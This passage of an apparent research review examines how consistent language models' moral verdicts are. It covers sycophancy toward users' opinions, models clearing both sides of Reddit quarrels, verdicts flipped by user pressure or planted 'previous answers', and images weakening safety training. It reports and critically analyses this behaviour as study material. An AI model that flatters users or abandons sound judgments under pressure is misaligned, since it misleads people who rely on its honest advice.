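Most of the tests described so far ask a model a question and record its answer. In an ordinary conversation, the user can reply, either with a new fact ("my daughter is in hospital") or only with an opinion ("I still think it's fine to cancel"). A model that changes its answers in response to reasons should respond much more to the fact than to the opinion, while one that changes them to suit people should respond to the opinion as well. These two kinds of model are hard to tell apart in practice, because an opinion can be evidence, and people often give reasons for a conclusion they already want.

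Developers say they want models to respond to reasons without flattering anyone. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior that Anthropic intends its model to have. Anthropic's summary says that Claude should show judgment and sensitivity, including where there is "moral uncertainty and disagreement". The February 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules, the Model Spec, included "Don't be sycophantic" and "Assume an objective point of view", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. These aims do not specify how much weight a user's disagreement deserves when a moral question has no agreed answer.

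### New facts and stated opinions

Tennant and colleagues tested both kinds of reply in 48,000 simulated conversations with GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have successors. They used 200 dilemmas, half about everyday life and half about what an AI agent should do. Each dilemma had one consideration in favor of acting and one against. In one everyday dilemma, buying cheap supplies from a dollar store would let a charity event go ahead on a small budget, but the goods come from sweatshops.

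The researchers varied the order of the two considerations, whether they came in one message or two, whether the user stated an opinion, and whether a later message added anything new. Each conversation ended with the user asking "So what do I do?" Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the advice on a nine-point scale from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it). On a sample of the replies, its scores exactly matched human raters' scores 86% of the time.

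Irrelevant remarks had no effect, but the researchers produced all of them with the prompt "Talk about the weather". A remark about the weather is easy to ignore, so the result is weak evidence about irrelevant details closer to the dilemma, such as the user's job.

Relevant new facts moved the scores on everyday dilemmas by up to 0.66 on average, though Claude's moved by no more than 0.4. Users' opinions moved the scores of GPT and the two Gemini models by only 0.04 to 0.13, and did not significantly move Claude's. The study also reports the largest of these shifts as 6.5%, which is 0.13 as a share of the two-point range from −1 to 1, not the share of verdicts that changed. Some individual scores moved by as much as 1.5, so an average of 0.13 could come from a slight shift in every case or from a shift of 1.5 in about one case in twelve.

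New facts appeared to move these models about five times as much as opinions did, but the comparison isn't clean because the facts came with a good deal of persuasion. A language model wrote them to push back against whatever the tested model had first recommended. In one conversation, Claude advised a guest to expose a resort that was exploiting local people and damaging the environment. The simulated guest replied that armed guards would search everyone's devices before the ferry left in two hours, then asked whether the only rational choice was to delete everything and drop the idea completely. Claude told the guest to stay safe, memorize the details and report the resort from home.

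That seems better advice than dropping the idea. A model that dropped it would have scored as more responsive to the new fact, but it might also have been giving in to the guest's plea.

The test of opinions was gentler. The researchers fixed the model's opening reply as "Well, what do you think you should do?", so the user gave an opinion before the model had given a verdict. In the published example, the user then asked what the model thought. The test shows how a user's opinion affects the model's first verdict, but not how readily a model abandons a verdict when someone disputes it.

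Where users' opinions had an effect, they also changed the models' explanations. After a user stated a preferred choice, the models wrote more passages justifying it, especially in the next reply. The models that moved most towards the user also wrote more of these passages. This fits the accommodation view better than the uncertainty view, since being unsure about a dilemma would not by itself make a model argue for the user's side.

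In the dilemmas about AI agents, facts in favor of acting had little effect on Claude's answers, but facts against acting still shifted them. If Claude were rigid in general, both kinds of facts would have had less effect, so it seems more likely that Claude is specifically reluctant to recommend risky action by AI systems. The difference could also come from the facts themselves, because the researchers did not check whether the facts on each side were equally persuasive.

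### Does order carry information?

Reversing the two considerations changed the verdict in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Some of these changes are probably random, because Tennant and colleagues ran each conversation only once and didn't measure how often the verdict changes when the order stays the same. But random changes wouldn't consistently favor either position, and all four models tended to side with whichever consideration came second. This tendency was significant when the considerations came in separate messages, but when both came in one message, their order made no significant difference to the average score.

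The comparison with a model that gets 3 + 1 right but 1 + 3 wrong therefore applies best to the single-message version, where the models did fairly well. Order can mean more in a conversation. Suppose a user mentions the sweatshops, the model advises against buying the supplies, and the user replies that the supplies would let the charity event go ahead. The reply sounds like an objection, although it would have been an ordinary detail if it had come first. People often answer advice with whatever they care about most, so a model could reasonably infer that this user wants to buy the supplies. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that later considerations might be a way of persuading the model.

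This inference would explain the order effect but not fully excuse it, because what the user wants doesn't make the sweatshops less bad. The models may also give too much weight to recent text. Researchers could separate these explanations by telling the models in advance that the two considerations will arrive in random order. If the models still favored the second one, they would not be treating the order as a clue about the user.

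Spreading the same considerations over two messages instead of one changed the verdict in 10% to 24% of cases. In the two-message version, the model gives advice on half of the case before it receives the other half. None of the conversations had more than five turns, so the study can't show whether verdicts drift further in longer ones.

### How far away the other view is

Wang and Koch varied the opposing view itself. They asked eight models to judge 78 dilemmas on a seven-point scale, including whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent significant harm to others. They reminded each model of its answer and presented an argument for another position, up to six points away. They tracked the probability of each answer so they could detect shifts too small to change the verdict.

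The models' preference for nearby positions was usually strong. When the suggested position was two points away, 70% of the probability that Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved from its first answer went to the suggested one, and for Qwen-3.7-Max the share was 80%. When the suggestion was at least four points away, models gave almost no probability to that exact position, and Claude gave it none in 157 trials.

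The models' average answers still moved towards distant suggestions. The average answer closed 30% to 50% of the gap when the suggestion was no more than two points away, and 7% to 24% when it was at least four points away. Part of this decline is arithmetic, because a model that always moved by one point would close 50% of a two-point gap but only 25% of a four-point gap. The highest figures in the two ranges are close to this pattern, but the lowest suggest that at least one model did respond less to distant views.

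Distance also depends on how extreme the first answer was. The opposing positions were on the other side of the scale, so a close one was possible only if the model had started near the middle. A model that starts there probably finds the dilemma evenly balanced, and the uncertainty view predicts that it will change its answer easily. Wang and Koch adjusted for this statistically and found that acceptance still fell with distance in seven of the eight models, significantly in five. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the exception, accepting suggestions most readily at a distance of four points. The adjustment helps, but it can't show how a model with an extreme view would respond to a mild objection from the other side, because the design contains no such cases.

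Four of the models also took a test with factual questions, and three of them showed no significant effect of distance. Wang and Koch conclude that the effect is specific to moral judgment. But the test had only 17 questions, and their format could explain the result. Each had two possible answers, and there is usually no sensible position between yes and no on a question of fact, whereas a view two points away on a moral question may be a sensible compromise.

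### Who holds the view, and how many agree

In a second experiment, Wang and Koch gave no argument. They mentioned a position the model had not favored and attributed it to the model itself, the user or another AI. The table shows how often three of the older models then preferred that position to their original answer.

| Model | "Your previous answer" | The user's answer | Another AI's answer |
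|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 61% |

GPT-4o was twice as likely to adopt a position presented as its own earlier answer as one presented as the user's. Sycophancy can't explain that difference, because a sycophantic model moves towards the user's view. The model may be keeping the conversation consistent, as the pattern-matching view would suggest. It might also be treating its earlier answer as evidence, much as people trust a decision they remember making carefully. But the earlier answer was made up, so a user could exploit this habit by making one up too.

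The effect was much weaker in newer models. When Wang and Koch presented the position as the model's own earlier answer, GPT-5.4 adopted it 12% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 19% of the time, although Qwen-3.7-Max still adopted it 42% of the time. Once a model had adopted a planted position, an argument for its original answer often failed to change it back. Qwen-2.5 kept the planted position 86% of the time, and the other models kept it 26% to 47% of the time.

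A third experiment placed each model in a discussion with three copies of itself that argued for assigned positions. The two weakest models, Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, lost confidence steadily as more of the copies disagreed. The five stronger models held their position against two opponents if they had one ally, and three of them were most confident in that situation. When all three copies disagreed, the stronger models ended up giving their first answer less than half of the probability in 41.5% of trials, compared with 91.5% for the weaker pair.

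Those averages hide an exception. Under unanimous opposition, the probability GPT-5.4 gave its first answer fell by 0.38, about as much as for Phi-4 (0.36) and Qwen-2.5 (0.39), while GPT-5.4-mini became more confident. The sizes of these changes are uncertain, because GPT-5.4-mini's reported gain of 0.39 with one ally seems impossibly large given its high starting confidence.

Wang and Koch treat the experiment as a test of social pressure, but each copy also gave an argument. A model facing three opponents had three arguments against its view and none in favor, so its change of mind might have been reasonable. A version where the copies only stated their verdicts would show how much the number of opponents matters on its own.

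### Can models tell good pressure from bad?

Kim and Flanigan gave the models no arguments, only notes saying that experts or most people favored one answer. The strongest version said that leading experts considered that answer the only correct one. They used 2,000 questions from a moral benchmark called ETHICS and 1,000 factual questions, and the notes sometimes supported the benchmark's answer and sometimes opposed it.

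The researchers wanted to know whether models follow good pressure more than bad. They compared two rates:

$$A = \frac{\text{BCR}}{\text{HCR}}$$

The *beneficial compliance rate* (BCR) is how often a model corrects a wrong first answer when the note supports the right one. The *harmful compliance rate* (HCR) is how often it abandons a right answer when the note supports the wrong one. A ratio of BCR to HCR above 1 means that models are more likely to follow helpful notes than harmful ones. The ratio averaged 1.58 on factual questions and 1.04 on moral questions. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models don't distinguish helpful from harmful pressure on moral questions.

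The moral ratio does not support that conclusion, because the models' first answers matched the benchmark only about half the time. Suppose a model answers 1,000 moral questions and would switch on 370 of them if a note opposed its answer. If a coin toss decides whether each first answer is labeled right or wrong, about 500 will count as right and 500 as wrong, with about 185 switches in each group. Both groups will have a switch rate of about 37%, so the ratio will be about 1, however well the model understands morality. Random labels would also produce a match rate of about 50%, though that does not prove the benchmark's labels were effectively random for these models.

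The factual results point the same way. The two models whose factual accuracy was closest to chance also had factual ratios near 1.

| Model | Accuracy, facts | Ratio, facts | Accuracy, morals | Ratio, morals | Right moral answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 3.26 | 48.6% | 1.17 | 13.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.6% | 2.43 | 49.4% | 1.12 | 10.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3% | 1.43 | 47.9% | 0.92 | 68.2% |
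| Mistral 24B | 74.3% | 2.25 | 49.8% | 1.01 | 45.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.8% | 0.85 | 49.7% | 1.12 | 36.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 71.2% | 0.75 | 50.1% | 1.03 | 43.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.2% | 1.32 | 50.3% | 0.96 | 38.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8% | 0.97 | 52.1% | 0.92 | 67.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.0% | 1.05 | 53.4% | 1.11 | 11.5% |

A tendency to choose one letter, suggested earlier as a reason for the low moral scores, would also push the ratio towards 1. Kim and Flanigan made each letter the right answer to half of the questions, and they argue that this stops a preference for either letter from distorting the rates. But if a model always first answered A, every note that opposed its answer would support B, whether the benchmark counted that note as helpful or harmful, so the two rates would be about the same. Kim and Flanigan do not report how often the models chose each letter, so this explanation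 remains possible.

The finding that models often changed their answers in response to notes without any argument still holds. Strongly worded notes reversed more answers than mild ones, and random variation can't explain the changes. When a model had given its first answer a probability above 0.9, fewer than 10% of those answers should change on a rerun, but misleading notes reversed 41.2% of them, compared with 19.3% for factual questions. These figures are exploratory and cover seven of the nine models. They leave out GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which were among the least likely to change their answers.

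The uncertainty view predicts that models switch most often when they are least confident. On factual questions, the switching rate fell steadily from 57.7% to 19.3% as confidence rose. On moral questions, however, models switched least often when they were least confident, at 19.6%. This would be a serious problem for the uncertainty view if the probabilities measured moral confidence, but they may only have measured a habit of choosing a particular letter. The figures also combine different models, so many of the low-confidence answers could have come from one model that was unsure but rarely switched.

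Deferring to experts is sometimes reasonable, and the models had no instruction to ignore the notes. When Kim and Flanigan instructed them not to conform to outside opinion without evidence, the rate of harmful switching on moral questions fell from 37.1% to 16.3%. Much of the switching therefore depended on how the models interpreted their task, as the accommodation view predicts.

### When self-defense backfires

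In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study of Reddit dilemmas, the pressure came from the narrator. The six lines meant to sway the verdict flipped 10.8% of verdicts, somewhat more than the small edits did. The largest effect came when the narrator reported that other people blamed them, which raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points.

The effect is modest, and part of it may be justified. If most people who know a couple think one of them overreacted, their opinion is some evidence of it. An admission such as "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is better evidence, because it adds a fact about the narrator's past behavior. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that their cues mix evidence with rhetoric, so these flips don't necessarily show that the models were too easily swayed.

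Self-justification contains much less evidence, and it backfired. When narrators said they had done nothing wrong, verdicts against them rose by 1.9 points, as in the case of the man who questioned his girlfriend's Earl Grey. *The Moral Cost of Agreement* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry. Models generally moved towards the moral ratings users stated, but strongly positive prompting had little effect or moved them the other way.

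These results count against the simplest version of the accommodation view, in which a model agrees with whoever is asking. But they are compatible with Tennant and colleagues' finding that some models move toward opinions the user states. "I think I should buy the supplies" is a tentative opinion about a future choice, while "I don't think I did anything wrong" defends past conduct and may sound like a lack of remorse. The Reddit study also used older models.

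### Taking both sides of one quarrel

A model can side with a user who hasn't argued with it. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, took 1,591 Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the narrator not at fault, and used GPT-4o to retell each one from the other person's point of view. They asked 11 models to judge each version, allowing only "YTA" (the narrator is at fault) or "NTA" (the narrator is not). On average, the models answered "NTA" to both narrators in 48% of the quarrels. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o, and between 49% and 68% for the others.

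In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks at a sports bar without making dinner. In the retelling, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go out for "a much-needed night with my coworkers". A model could clear both because it flatters whoever is writing, or because it judges that neither did anything terrible, a verdict the forum allows but the test does not. The mother's version is also more sympathetic than the child's, so a reader who saw only hers might reasonably take her side.

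*Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Alexis Wang, 2026) found that 52% of the retellings had lost important details. Using only the faithful retellings lowered the measured rate of double clearing by 13 percentage points, but the rate was still substantial.

Another experiment by Cheng and colleagues suggests that much of the remainder has little to do with pleasing the user. They rewrote the posts in the third person, so the person asking was no longer part of the quarrel. The rate at which models cleared both sides fell only from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o and from 68% to 64% for Llama 3 8B, and it rose slightly for Llama 3.3 70B. If these models had mainly been flattering the narrator, the rate should have dropped much further. The models may be lenient towards everyone, or they may accept a one-sided account whoever presents it. Either would still be bad for someone who wants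 to know whether to apologize.

Newer models do better in some settings, but their results depend heavily on how people access them. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) repeated the test on 1,000 pairs in May 2026. They compared consumer chatbots with the programming interfaces (APIs) that developers and most researchers use.

| Model | Cleared both sides through the API | Cleared both sides in the consumer chatbot |
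|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Random variation does not plausibly explain gaps this large, since three separate runs in the chatbots gave the same classification for 91% of the pairs. Companies add their own instructions to their chatbots, often to make them warmer, and Klem and Peters suggest that this could make the models more agreeable. They did not test individual instructions, so the cause is unknown. For DeepSeek, they suggest that a Chinese emphasis on social harmony may favor consistent judgments. That explanation is weak, because DeepSeek's model cleared both sides almost twice as often through the API as in the chatbot.

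## Dilemmas shown in pictures and in text

A user can also pose a moral question to a model with a picture. It is hard to test whether the model gives the same verdict as it would in text, because a picture and a written description rarely contain exactly the same facts. *Moral and Affective Film Set (MAAFS)* (2018) notes that readers have to imagine missing details, whereas images and videos supply them.

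### The same dilemma in three forms

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, directly compared dilemmas shown in pictures with dilemmas in text. They built a program, the Moral Dilemma Simulation, that writes dilemmas and draws each one as a scene from a simple video game. They used it to produce 84,240 samples and gave them to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, LLaMA-3.2-90B, LLaVA-v1.6-34B and two sizes of Qwen3-VL (8B and 32B). Newer models now outperform all six.

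Each dilemma came in three forms. In the text form, the model received a typed description ending in a yes-or-no question, such as whether to press a button that diverts a trolley. In the image form, it received only a picture with the description printed inside it. In the caption form, the model first described the picture and copied the printed words, then answered from what it had written, without the picture.

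The caption form controls for extra detail. A picture shows details that the typed description leaves out, such as the scenery, and these might change a model's verdict whether it sees them or reads about them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model presses the button in 60% of the typed dilemmas, 55% of the captioned ones and 30% of the pictures. The extra detail would account for 5 points of the 30-point drop, and working directly from the picture would account for the other 25.

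The control isn't perfect, because the caption instructions required the model to describe the consequences and the moral conflict, so it had already done some of the thinking before it answered. In the image form, it had to read the words, interpret the scene and reply with a single "yes" or "no". This difference can't fully explain a gap between images and text, since the typed dilemmas also required an immediate one-word answer. But a model may need the preparation more when it has to find the facts in a picture.

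### Lives saved and lives lost

In one set of 2,105 samples, Yang and colleagues varied the ratio of people saved to people killed if the model acted, from 1:10 to 10:1. In text, LLaMA-3.2-90B chose to act about 10% of the time at the worst ratio and 60% at the best. With images, it acted between 30% and 35% of the time at every ratio. For most models, captions of the images gave much the same results as text, so the extra detail in the images doesn't explain the change.

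These figures imply that LLaMA's verdict changed on at least a quarter of the dilemmas at the best ratio and at least a fifth at the worst. Killing ten people to save one is not a close question, so the uncertainty view can't explain why LLaMA approved of it about three times as often in pictures as in text, unless the model failed to take in the numbers.

LLaVA changed even more, acting about 10% of the time in text and nearly always with images. Yang and colleagues say that the images bypassed its safety alignment, although they had included LLaVA as an example of a model with little safety training. Its usual answer changed from "no" to "yes", but the ratio also made almost no difference to its answers in any of the three forms.

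Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception, remaining about as sensitive to the number of lives at stake with images as with text. Qwen3-VL-32B was also more consistent than the 8B version, which barely distinguished between saving one life and saving five when given a picture.

A second set of 71,895 samples varied one feature of a dilemma at a time. The table shows how two of these features affected the log-odds of acting. The percentages show how each effect would change how often a model acts if it would otherwise act half the time.

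| Feature and model | Text | Caption | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harming someone as a means, LLaMA-3.2-90B | −0.42 (40%) | −0.24 (44%) | +0.06 (51%) |
| Harming someone as a means, GPT-4o-mini | not significant | −0.02 (50%) | +0.15 (54%) |
| Benefiting from the act, LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −0.17 (46%) | −0.05 (49%) | +0.46 (61%) |

In text, LLaMA was less likely to choose to act if that meant using someone's death as a means of saving others, but this difference disappeared with images. More than a third of the change had already occurred with captions, so the picture isn't responsible for all of it. LLaVA's change may also matter less than it seems, because for a model that already answers "yes" 95% of the time, adding 0.46 to the log-odds raises the rate only to about 97%.

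With images, nearly all of the models' preferences between groups also shrank towards zero. In text, the models had favored humans over animals, the young over the old, civilians over criminals, women over men and the poor over the rich. Yang and colleagues treat the change as a loss of moral judgment, which is reasonable for the preference for humans over animals. But a model that stops considering people's sex or wealth when deciding whom to save has arguably become fairer.

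A third set, based on the trolley problem, seems to contradict this. When Qwen3-VL-8B worked from pictures instead of captions, the number of people fell from about 22% of the total influence on its decisions to under 5%, while who the people were rose from 58% to 95%. Because these are shares of a total, the second share would rise if the number of people stopped mattering, even if who they were had no stronger effect than before.

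### Intuition or missing facts

Yang and colleagues explain their results by analogy with dual-process theory, which holds that people have a fast, intuitive way of judging and a slow, deliberate one. They propose that images activate an intuitive pathway in models, which overrides the more careful reasoning models do in text. Ignoring the numbers fits this idea, but a greater willingness to harm someone as a means does not, because the theory holds that the fast, emotional response stops people from doing so. *Bilinguals on the footbridge* (2024) describes a similar proposal, that people who picture the harmful act less vividly are more willing to sacrifice someone. If models responded to pictures in the same way, seeing the dilemma should have made them more reluctant.

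The evidence that pictures bypass safety training is also weak. Yang and colleagues describe Gemini's refusal rate in text as high, but in their appendix it is about 1% or less, and it falls to 0.5% or less with images. Gemini also retained more of its sensitivity to numbers than the other models did.

A simpler explanation is that the models misread the numbers. To rule this out, the researchers asked them to copy the printed text. They report that every model was more than 95% accurate, but the detailed results for the trolley set are lower, at 67% for GPT-4o-mini and 84% for LLaMA, counting refusals as failures. Every model passed on the set that varied the numbers.

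Even there, the test doesn't show whether a model read and used the numbers correctly, because it measures how many characters match. In one dilemma, a hazard might kill 7 people and the policy to prevent it might kill 70. A model that misread 70 as 7 would still score above 99%, but it would treat the two death tolls as equal. A model can also read a number correctly without using it. Qwen3-VL-8B copied this set with 99.9% accuracy, yet its verdicts became much less sensitive to the numbers. A better check would have been to ask each model, immediately after its verdict, how many people its choice would kill.

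The pictures' artificial style could also matter. A model might give deaths less weight when the scene looks like a video game. On the accommodation view, this would be a change in the apparent task. It could explain why LLaVA became likely to choose sacrificing almost anyone. It doesn't explain why LLaMA became more likely to choose killing ten people to save one but less likely to choose killing one to save ten. The study can't test the effect of style directly because all its pictures share the same style.

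Yang and colleagues also suggest that developers apply safety training mainly to text. Weaker safety training on images is plausible and would fit the larger Qwen model's better results, but so would almost any explanation in which more capable models do better.

The results make most sense if the models gave too little weight to everything in the picture, including the printed words. The drawings couldn't show the characters' wealth, health or education, so the models could learn about these only by reading. The researchers report that preferences based on these traits also faded for nearly all groups. If so, the characters' striking appearance can't explain the fading. A model that misses such details would fall back on a default answer, which would be "yes" for LLaVA and usually "no" for LLaMA.

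Two more conditions would test this, one with the description printed on a blank background and the other with the picture next to a typed description. If models ignored the numbers even on a blank background, the scene would not be the cause. If they ignored the numbers when the typed description was next to the picture, the scene would be distracting them.

### Do models use the same evidence as people?

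Park, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-SCALE*, provide separate evidence that models make too little use of pictures. They paired each of 8,444 images with several short descriptions of actions, 21,977 in total. Three people rated how acceptable each action was, from 1 to 5, and recorded whether their judgment depended on the text, the image or both. In one example, someone who has overheated accepts an opened bottle of water from an older stranger. The action sounds risky from the text alone, but the image shows a concerned adult and a visibly overheated person in a public place in daylight. People rated the action as neutral.

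The image mattered to people's judgments in 82% of the cases, either alone or together with the text. The researchers then asked six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, to rate the actions and explain their ratings. They used GPT-4o to check whether each explanation depended on the image or only mentioned it.

In cases where people had needed the image, 54% to 79% of the models' explanations did not depend on it. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rate, although it almost never based a verdict on something that wasn't in the image. These rates are approximate because GPT-4o agreed with human reviewers on only 71.5% of a sample.

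Removing the image is a more direct test. In cases where the explanation seemed to depend on the image, Park and colleagues replaced the image with plain gray and asked for a new rating. The rating moved by at least one point only 31% to 44% of the time. When the explanation seemed to depend on the text and they replaced the text with a placeholder, the rating moved 49% to 66% of the time. The gap between these rates is weak evidence, since removing the text also removes the action the model is supposed to judge. But if a verdict depends on a picture, it should usually change when the picture is removed, and most of these did not. Some of the changes may also be noise, and the researchers don't report how often ratings moved when they removed nothing.

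The models also struggled to compare actions that shared an image. When people's average ratings of two actions differed by at least a point, the models ranked them correctly 53% to 62% of the time, with half credit for ties. In a similar test, one person's ranking matched the ranking of two others 72% of the time. The models did worst on pairs where people had judged one action from the image alone and the other needed both image and text. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked 40% to 44% of these pairs correctly, which is not clearly different from guessing.

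All the images came from AI image generators, so Park and colleagues repeated part of the evaluation on 1,000 real photographs. An overall ranking score changed by no more than 0.01. This is only mildly reassuring, because that score was about 0.94 for every model even though the models often misranked actions that shared an image.

### Ticks, crosses and users who object

In *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared pressure from pictures with pressure from users. They tested 23 open-weight models from the Qwen, InternVL, LLaVA and Gemma families on Moralise, a collection of 2,566 real images with accompanying text. They asked each model whether the behavior in each example was morally wrong, then applied several kinds of pressure and counted how often the models changed their answers.

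| Pressure | Average flip rate, by type of moral issue |
|---|---|
| A user denies the verdict, up to five times | 58% to 60% |
| An invented background, typed in the prompt | 41% to 45% |
| The same background, printed on the image | 23% to 27% |
| A tick or cross in the corner of the image | 12% to 13% |

User denial flipped almost five times as many verdicts as the visual hints, but it also put much stronger pressure on the model. The user told the model that it was wrong and must give the opposite answer, then repeated this if the model refused. The visual hint was a tick or cross that appeared once, with no explanation. A model that complied with the user may have been obeying an order without changing its moral judgment.

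The two middle rows are a fairer comparison because the same words appear as text in one and inside the image in the other. In both, another model had invented a historical or cultural setting meant to reverse the verdict. Some of these settings may have given good reasons to change the verdict, but those reasons are equally good in text or in an image. The models changed their verdicts much less often when the words were part of the image, which again suggests that they give less weight to information in pictures.

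A model can also look firm because it ignores pictures. LLaVA-v1.6-7B changed fewer than 1% of its verdicts after a tick or cross, but 96% after the user denied them. Liu and colleagues attribute this apparent resistance in older models to poor visual perception. Larger models weren't reliably firmer when users denied their verdicts. Gemma 3 27B changed 90% of its verdicts and the 4B version 78%, while InternVL3-38B changed only 14%.

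In *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026) challenged models with a single objection and removed the captions, so the models had to judge from the picture alone. They tested 13 models on 1,264 images from Moralise and 600 synthetic ones. Open models flipped 33.5% of their verdicts on the real images and 42.9% on the synthetic ones, while proprietary models flipped 7.3% and 16.4%. Without one proprietary model, Qwen-VL-Max, that group's averages fall to 4.7% and 8.6%.

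The averages also combine very different behavior, as these results for the real images show.

| Model | Said "wrong" at first | Said "wrong" after the objection | No clear verdict, before and after | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 50.7% | 99.9% | 2.5%, 0% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 72.4% | 97.2% | 0%, 1.1% | 27.0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 22.6% | 83.5% | 0%, 0% | 65.6% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 89.0% | 70.1% | 0%, 0% | 40.9% |
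| GPT-4o | 44.7% | 31.5% | 22.2%, 45.4% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.3% | 51.7% | 1.3%, 2.6% | 3.6% |

After an objection, the two small Qwen models called nearly everything wrong. Qwen2-VL-2B never switched from "wrong" to "not wrong", whereas a sycophantic model would switch in both directions because the user always disputes its last answer. On the synthetic images, its flip rate was 73%, exactly the share it had first called "not wrong". Rabby and colleagues accept that these models were partly defaulting to one answer instead of reconsidering.

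GPT-4o's low flip rate makes it look firmer than it was, because the study doesn't count a withdrawn verdict as a flip. The share of images on which it gave no clear verdict doubled after the objection. Withdrawing a verdict may be sensible when a photograph is ambiguous, but not when it clearly shows cruelty.

Some of the pictures were probably ambiguous without their captions. Half of the synthetic images showed wrongdoing, yet most models classified fewer than half of them correctly. A model that can't identify what is happening in a picture has little basis for keeping its answer.

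A gentler objection, which only hinted at another answer, had almost no effect. On a sample of 130 images, three of four models never changed their verdict, and the fourth changed it on two. One of the three, LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, had changed its verdict 40.9% of the time after the firm objection. Rabby and colleagues also tested four models on 100 photographs of everyday scenes, and the models changed their verdicts between 0% and 6% of the time. They conclude that moral content makes models more sycophantic. A simpler explanation is that ordinary scenes contain nothing wrong, so the answer is obvious.

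Both studies show that users can overturn a model's verdicts about images, as they can in text conversations. Neither study repeated the users' objections with the same situations described only in text, so the results don't show whether images make verdicts easier to overturn.

### What people do when they see a dilemma

Few comparable experiments have been done on people, because researchers have relied mostly on text, as *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)* (2018) points out. The closest ones use virtual reality, where participants usually act as well as watch. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviewed 29 papers and found a general trend towards sacrificing fewer people to save more. In one trolley experiment, 95% of participants did so in virtual reality and 76% in text.

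The difference can be much larger in the footbridge dilemma. In *Virtual Morality* (2016), 10% of participants who read the dilemma said that pushing the man was acceptable, and 10% said they would do it. In virtual reality, 63% pushed him. The paper suggests that participants who saw the outcome gave the deaths more weight relative to the act of pushing, whereas Yang and colleagues think that pictures distract models from outcomes.

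These results don't show that pictures made people more sensitive to numbers, though, because most such experiments keep the numbers fixed. If Yang and colleagues had tested LLaVA only on dilemmas with five people against one, it too would have seemed to favor saving the larger group. Its insensitivity to the numbers became apparent only because they varied the ratio.

In traffic dilemmas, the format seems to matter less. *How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019) compared six conditions that varied in realism, time limits and the use of virtual reality, and found no strong influence on people's decisions. Emotion doesn't reliably explain the differences that do appear. *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (2017) describes one experiment in which more emotionally aroused participants were less willing to sacrifice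 someone, and another in which both arousal and willingness were higher in a 3D simulation than in text.

People can also seem indifferent to how many people are harmed when they haven't fully seen what is in front of them. In one driving study that Pucci and Gagliardi reviewed, 32 people had two seconds to react in poor visibility. Even when they could avoid five pedestrians without hitting anyone else, only 62.5% made the choice that minimized harm. Eye-tracking showed that they glanced to the sides less at the critical moment, which explains the result more plausibly than indifference to hitting five people.

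## What longer reasoning and further training change

Many tests of moral judgment ask models for an immediate verdict. If models change their answers because they think too little, letting them reason first should make the answers steadier, and there is some support for this. There is little support for the idea that training a model to be steadier also improves its judgment, as we would expect if steady answers reflected understanding.

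### Reasoning before the verdict

*Reasoning models* write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the 1,200 Reddit posts from their test of answer formats to four of these models: o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. All four now have newer successors. When the answer format changed, 19.4% of the models' verdicts flipped, from 17.2% for o3-mini to 22.9% for QwQ-32B.

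Ordinary models had flipped 22% to 28% of verdicts between the structured formats, so the study concludes that deliberation doesn't remove the disagreement. That is true, but reasoning may have reduced it more than this comparison suggests. Those rates come only from the 100 unaltered posts. On all 1,200, the ordinary models' verdicts in the structured formats disagreed 32.4% of the time. If flips were counted the same way for both groups, the reasoning models flipped about 40% less often. But they also differed from the ordinary models in size and training, so reasoning may not be the cause. A cleaner test would switch reasoning on and off in the same model.

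*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tested six OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, on 100 scenarios from moral benchmarks. Asking the models to reason in four set steps raised their accuracy, measured as agreement with the benchmarks' labels, from 53.8% to 60.8%. The gain disappeared when the prompt also told them to use a single ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. This suggests that organized reasoning helps when a model can weigh several kinds of reason. The experiment didn't test whether the answers became steadier.

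### Why rechecking goes with unstable verdicts

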